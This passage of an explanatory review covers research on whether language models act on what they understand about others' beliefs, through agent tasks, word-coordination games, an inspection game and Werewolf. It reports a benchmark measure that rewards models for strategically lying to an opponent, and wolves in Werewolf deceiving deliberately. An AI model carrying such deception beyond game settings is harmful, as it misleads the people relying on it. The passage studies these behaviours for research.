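A researcher who chose the model with the best answers would have picked the worst of these four at achieving the goals. The most successful model gave the worst answers. Each model succeeded more often on tasks for which it had answered the questions correctly, but the difference was small for GPT-5, which achieved 74 goals for which it had failed the questions.

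Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs from the others, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make tasks in this format easier. Another possibility is that an agent can choose a simple plan, whereas the questions make it follow a story that someone else arranged. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag version of the task, but its success varied more than theirs when the same goals appeared in different settings, such as a hotel or a military base. In every setting, the other characters went wherever the model sent them, which real people might not do.

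### Choosing the same word

Coordination games involve no interview questions and no conversation. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list without communicating. The copies need a Schelling point, an option that each player picks because it expects the other to pick it too.

In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose among "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". Both players always know which of them knows the other's profession. If both do, "stitches" suits both. If only the tailor does, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. If neither does, the researchers expect "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

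The researchers tested 14 models in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose the expected word in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third unless it was prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. Most models matched on the expected word in 20% to 30% of games in the second condition. Often the model playing the tailor correctly identified the surgeon as uninformed but still chose "fabric" or "stitches".

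Players are scored as a pair, so the score understates how well individual players do. If each copy independently chooses the expected word half the time, they will match on it in a quarter of games. Two players who choose at random will also match on some word in a quarter of games, but on the expected one in only a sixteenth. Rocca and colleagues therefore report accidental matches separately, and these became less common when models had to reason in writing. Many of the reasoning traces from failed games described both players' knowledge correctly. Reading such a trace or interviewing the model would have suggested that it understood the situation, but its choice did not follow from that understanding.

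This is a small pilot study with no human baseline, and people might not choose the expected words either. In the last condition, two players could reasonably agree on "bicycle" because it comes first in the alphabet, without thinking about anyone's profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game but also wrote the scenarios and labelled the traces, which may have given it an advantage and makes its judgements of the other models less independent.

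### What a long series of choices reveals

Researchers can tell little from a single choice about how a player reached it, but with a long series of choices they can compare explanations. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People and models played 150 rounds as the employee, against a program that adapted to their choices.

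The researchers fitted several mathematical models to these choices. In the simplest, the employee repeats choices that have been rewarded. In "fictitious play", the employee estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that estimate. In "influence play", the employee also considers how its own choices will change what the employer expects, which requires a second-order belief. Influence play best fitted the choices of both people and GPT-5, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people did.

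An interview could hardly provide this much detail about how a player's beliefs affect its choices from round to round. But the best-fitting model is only the best of those the researchers tried. When they used it to simulate GPT-5, the simulation switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 itself switched in 53%. The same equations reproduced people's behaviour much more closely.

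In a second game, a form of rock, paper, scissors, GPT-5 outperformed people and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The conditions favoured GPT-5, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had no time limit, whereas people had to remember the rounds and respond within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what a player knows from how well the player applies it.

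### When an action is worse evidence than an answer

An agent can fail at a task for many reasons besides misunderstanding someone. Ackerman's seven weakest models could usually say what B wrongly believed, yet they acted no better than chance. From their actions alone, a researcher could not have told them apart from models that understood nothing.

A model may also understand the situation but refuse to do what earns the most points. Ackerman included a measure of strategic deception, on which a model should lie to an opponent who would otherwise answer correctly. An honest model therefore looks as though it can't tell what its opponent believes. The more capable models scored 14.8% on this measure without a reasoning trace, and only 28.6% when the prompt listed what everyone believed. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, possibly because of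 how the companies had trained the models' characters.

Different beliefs can lead to the same action, too. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose what a listener would do when a speaker asked, "Can you open the window?" If the listener knows that the handle is broken and the speaker does not, the listener should say so. The listener should also say so if both know but the listener is unaware that the speaker does, so the right choice doesn't show what the listener thinks the speaker knows. They found that the model often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs, but they tested it in November 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

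An agent can do well even when its beliefs about its opponent are wrong. In the inspection game, Sohail and colleagues prompted some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash then predicted significantly worse than chance, yet its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 per round. The prompt may have helped simply by making its play less repetitive. Without the prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 chose to work in fewer than 5% of rounds, a pattern that an adaptive employer can easily exploit. Across the groups of players, those that switched choices more often also tended to earn more.

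Final results are especially hard to interpret in games with many players. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a separate program to calculate how likely each player in Werewolf was to hold each role. In 200 pairs of games, the villagers' side won 20.5% of the time without these estimates and 39.0% when agents could see them. But the agents' actions agreed with the estimates only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates to the wolves alone helped the villagers more than giving them to the villagers alone. Gao and colleagues therefore don't claim that better beliefs caused the extra wins.

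An action that contradicts a belief may be a mistake, a sensible response to something the estimate left out, or a deliberate deception. In the game Werewolf, for example, a wolf can be playing well when it votes to eliminate a player it knows to be innocent.

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a bad move by giving a copy of the agent the belief it should have reached and letting it choose again. If the copy acts well, as most of the more capable models Ackerman tested did, the original either lacked the belief or had it in a form it couldn't use. If the copy still acts badly, as Llama-3 did after learning its opponent's next move, the problem is probably in the planning, the incentives or the model's habits.
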